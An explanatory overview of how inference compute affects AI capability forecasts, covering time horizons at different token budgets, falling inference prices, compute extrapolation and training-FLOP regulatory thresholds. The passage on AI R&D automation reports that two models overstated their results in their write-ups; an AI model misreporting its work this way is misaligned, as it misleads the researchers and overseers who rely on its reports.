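The time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Larger budgets therefore cannot account for all recent progress, at least in this field.

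They do make a large difference to the level, however. The next table gives the horizons at two token limits and divides each limit by its horizon to give the number of tokens the model may use per hour of human work.

| | Horizon, 2.5M tokens | Horizon, 50M tokens | Tokens per human hour, 2.5M limit | Tokens per human hour, 50M limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 3.8M | 12.5M |
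| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 1.3M | 3.6M |

At the frontier, with a token limit 20 times higher, the horizon is seven times longer, so the limit per hour of human work rises by a factor of 2.9. In Greenblatt's terms, about two thirds of the increase in the limit, on a logarithmic scale, comes from larger tasks and one third from higher spending relative to a person doing the same work. This split is rough because the table lists token limits, and models often use fewer tokens than they are allowed.

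The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Each trend holds its token limit fixed, so the difference means newer models are better at using a large budget. An evaluator who raised the limit between tests would measure even faster growth. Suppose the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens grew from 20 minutes to 2 hours in a year, and the evaluator switched to 50 million tokens for the last test. The recorded horizon would rise from 20 minutes to 14 hours, a factor of about 42. The higher limit would account for a factor of about 7, slightly more than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

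AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time it took a person, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer. This supports Greenblatt's view that much of the extra spending reflects larger tasks.

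The fit may underestimate how fast token needs grow with task length, though. It excludes tasks that no agent solved within its limit, and these are probably the long tasks that need the most tokens. In AISI's own illustration, token needs also grow faster than the fitted exponent implies, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one.

Equal token limits don't guarantee equal computation either, because a newer model may have more active parameters. A study that fixed the cost in dollars would be a better test of Ord's argument, but it couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in profit margins.

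### What newer models do with more tokens

Some of the gain comes from newer models needing fewer tokens for some tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues (2026), whose results METR quotes, attribute most of the improvement between generations to newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, so an older model given more tokens would not necessarily catch up. Although newer models did better on average, AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

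Ruiloba Portilla compared models by half-year of release on science, mathematics and other exam-style benchmarks. The best models from later periods scored higher with the same number of tokens. On most benchmarks, the highest-scoring model also used more tokens in later periods. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that newer models gain more. The tests probably explain much of the difference, because an exam question takes a limited amount of work, while an agent on a long task can keep testing and repairing its solution.

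*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that models have also become better at using more tokens than they used in training. During reinforcement learning, a model might use at most 100,000 tokens on a problem. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have gained little beyond their training lengths, but some recent models keep improving far past theirs. Tillman calls this ability compute extrapolation.

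Tillman sets the reference point at the per-task budget below which 99% of training compute was used, so that a few unusual training tasks don't distort the measure. A model can then be described by how many times that budget it can use before more compute stops helping, and by how steep the gains beyond the budget are compared with those inside the training range. Outsiders can't calculate either number, because laboratories don't publish the compute used per training task. If Tillman is right that laboratories learned to make models benefit from budgets beyond the training range only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields, a trend fitted to 2025 would miss much of the effect.

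Epoch AI found that progress since the first reasoning models had accelerated mainly on programming and mathematics metrics. Answers in these fields are easy to check, which makes both reinforcement learning and long inference runs more effective, so the acceleration doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The same growth rate may not apply to work without reliable feedback. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model in AISI's study levelled off within its usual budget.

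### A 13-fold fall in price

The main reply to Ord is that inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the cost was falling five- to tenfold each year, according to gu-log's summary of the exchange, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Roodman and Bye (2026) later estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 13-fold a year.

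Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching each score over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell fastest just after models first reached a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

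The price fall comes from better models, cheaper hardware and lower margins, so it does not mean that a user can draw 13 times as many samples from the same model each year. In the GPQA example, the user has switched from o3 to a newer and probably much smaller model that needs less computation to reach the same score.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates some of these effects using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%, so a budget that bought 100 samples from a model would buy about 110 a year later. A forecaster who treated the 13-fold fall as extra samples would expect 1,300 and badly overestimate the gain. If coverage follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, 110 samples remove about 3% of the misses that remained at 100, while 1,300 would remove more than half.

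Zhu's quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. This is much less than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, probably because they follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider range of models on sale. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those that models may have seen in training left the ranking of models almost unchanged but shifted the yearly price change by 0.49 log points.

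Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' index at a fixed score fell by a median of 73-fold a year, or by a weighted average of 27-fold if the lowest score level is excluded. These estimates all show costs falling, but the rates differ too much for a forecast to rely on any one of them.

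Zhu's result for completed tasks is the most relevant to Ord. Reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell, so the price of a completed task stopped falling. This is consistent with the 13-fold figure because users were buying different work. Someone who needs only last year's quality can buy it for much less, but many users choose a newer model that uses more tokens. *The Price of Progress*, quoted by METR, similarly concludes that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper while frontier performance keeps requiring higher spending.

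For most forecasts, then, Ord's price limit works better as a delay than as a ceiling. If a model can do a task but costs ten times too much, a 13-fold yearly fall in price makes the task affordable in about 11 months, or about six at the faster rate for newly reached scores. If the first success was very expensive, ordinary use can therefore come a year or more after the first demonstration, so forecasters should give the two dates separately. This assumes that prices fall as fast on long agent tasks as on short benchmark questions, which Roodman and Bye did not test.

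The supply of computation also limits how fast inference budgets can grow. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year, while raw computing capacity grows 2.6-fold. If task lengths at the frontier grow tenfold a year and tokens grow in proportion, there will not be enough capacity for every user to run tasks that long. Either models will have to use fewer tokens for the same work, or a shrinking share of tasks can be that long.

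### When more spending doesn't help

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

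A training run shows whether a method works, so the difficulty in the experiment was more likely in finding an idea worth testing. The experiment covers one research problem, however, and doesn't establish what a budget ten or a hundred times larger would have achieved.

Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model inference across 36 long research and engineering tasks and found a similar weakness. In their review, which used language models as judges, only 3 of the 252 best solutions counted as novel. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques, often with good scores. Given the gap between average and best results, more runs would probably have raised the scores further, but there is little sign that they would have made original methods common.

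*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) varied the information, time and underlying model given to agents that had to find and operate published scientific models on four tasks. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. About 54% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same set-up, so with only one run per budget, a lucky result could easily look like a benefit of the larger budget.

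### Thresholds set in training FLOPs

Some laws and proposals regulate models according to the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶. Ruiloba Portilla examines a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOPs and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ and post-training runs above 10²³.

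Training compute is attractive as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, but it works only if it predicts capability reasonably well. Ord suggests two ways inference scaling might undermine it. Users could make a model below the threshold more capable by using more inference compute on each task. Developers could also use large amounts of inference compute to produce high-quality solutions, train a similar-sized model on them, then repeat the process with the improved model.

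The Llama 3 models show how the first route could work. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ training FLOPs would allow the 8B model but prohibit the 70B. At equal inference compute, the 8B model did better on formal proofs, so the limit would not have prevented that capability. It would have had more effect on competitive programming, where the 70B model did better.

On some science and mathematics benchmarks, reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, according to Ruiloba Portilla. In the same analysis, making up for each order of magnitude less training compute took 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference tokens. Even if that ratio held over larger gaps, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would need roughly 4,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷.

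It probably would not hold, because scores levelled off as models used more tokens in every release period examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. On the programming benchmark SciCode, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from extra tokens as gpt-oss-20b did, although the smaller model gained more on a customer-service benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for the expected gain from inference.

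There are good reasons to doubt that the levelling off is permanent. The analysis covers single benchmark runs and leaves out repeated sampling with a verifier, the method that lets inference compute replace the most training compute. Its figures for training compute are also only estimates for most proprietary models. AISI's curves for agents were often still rising at the highest budgets, and Tillman believes that compute extrapolation may have no absolute ceiling in many cases. If that is right, a model's score at an ordinary budget would be a much poorer guide to what it can do with a larger one.

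The evidence on Ord's second route is less direct. Smaller, overtrained models and falling inference costs make it cheaper to generate training data, but Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether laboratories repeat the process as Ord describes. A compute threshold can cover part of this route if a model's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data before deployment, as it does under the EU's AI Act. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss that compute.

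Defenders of training thresholds can therefore keep them as a first filter and lower them as inference improves, but a lower threshold also covers many harmless models. Critics want regulators to consider more than the model itself. Some propose that developers declare the inference budgets they expect, test models at several budgets and keep logs of the models' reasoning. Others would regulate deployed systems, companies, agents or cloud providers, since the same model can be much more capable with better tools and more computation. These measures could catch what a training threshold misses, but most of them take effect after the model exists, and controls on cloud providers are of little use once someone can run a copy on private hardware.

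Testing at several budgets has the broadest support among evaluators. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues for reporting performance as a function of compute and for updating companies' safety frameworks to cover realistic high-compute use. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which extra tokens don't let a model solve harder tasks. Finding that point can be expensive. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a run of that size would cost about $1,000 if nearly all the tokens were cached input and $50,000 if they were all output. A government institute and a well-funded attacker can both pay that for a few tasks, but the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed.
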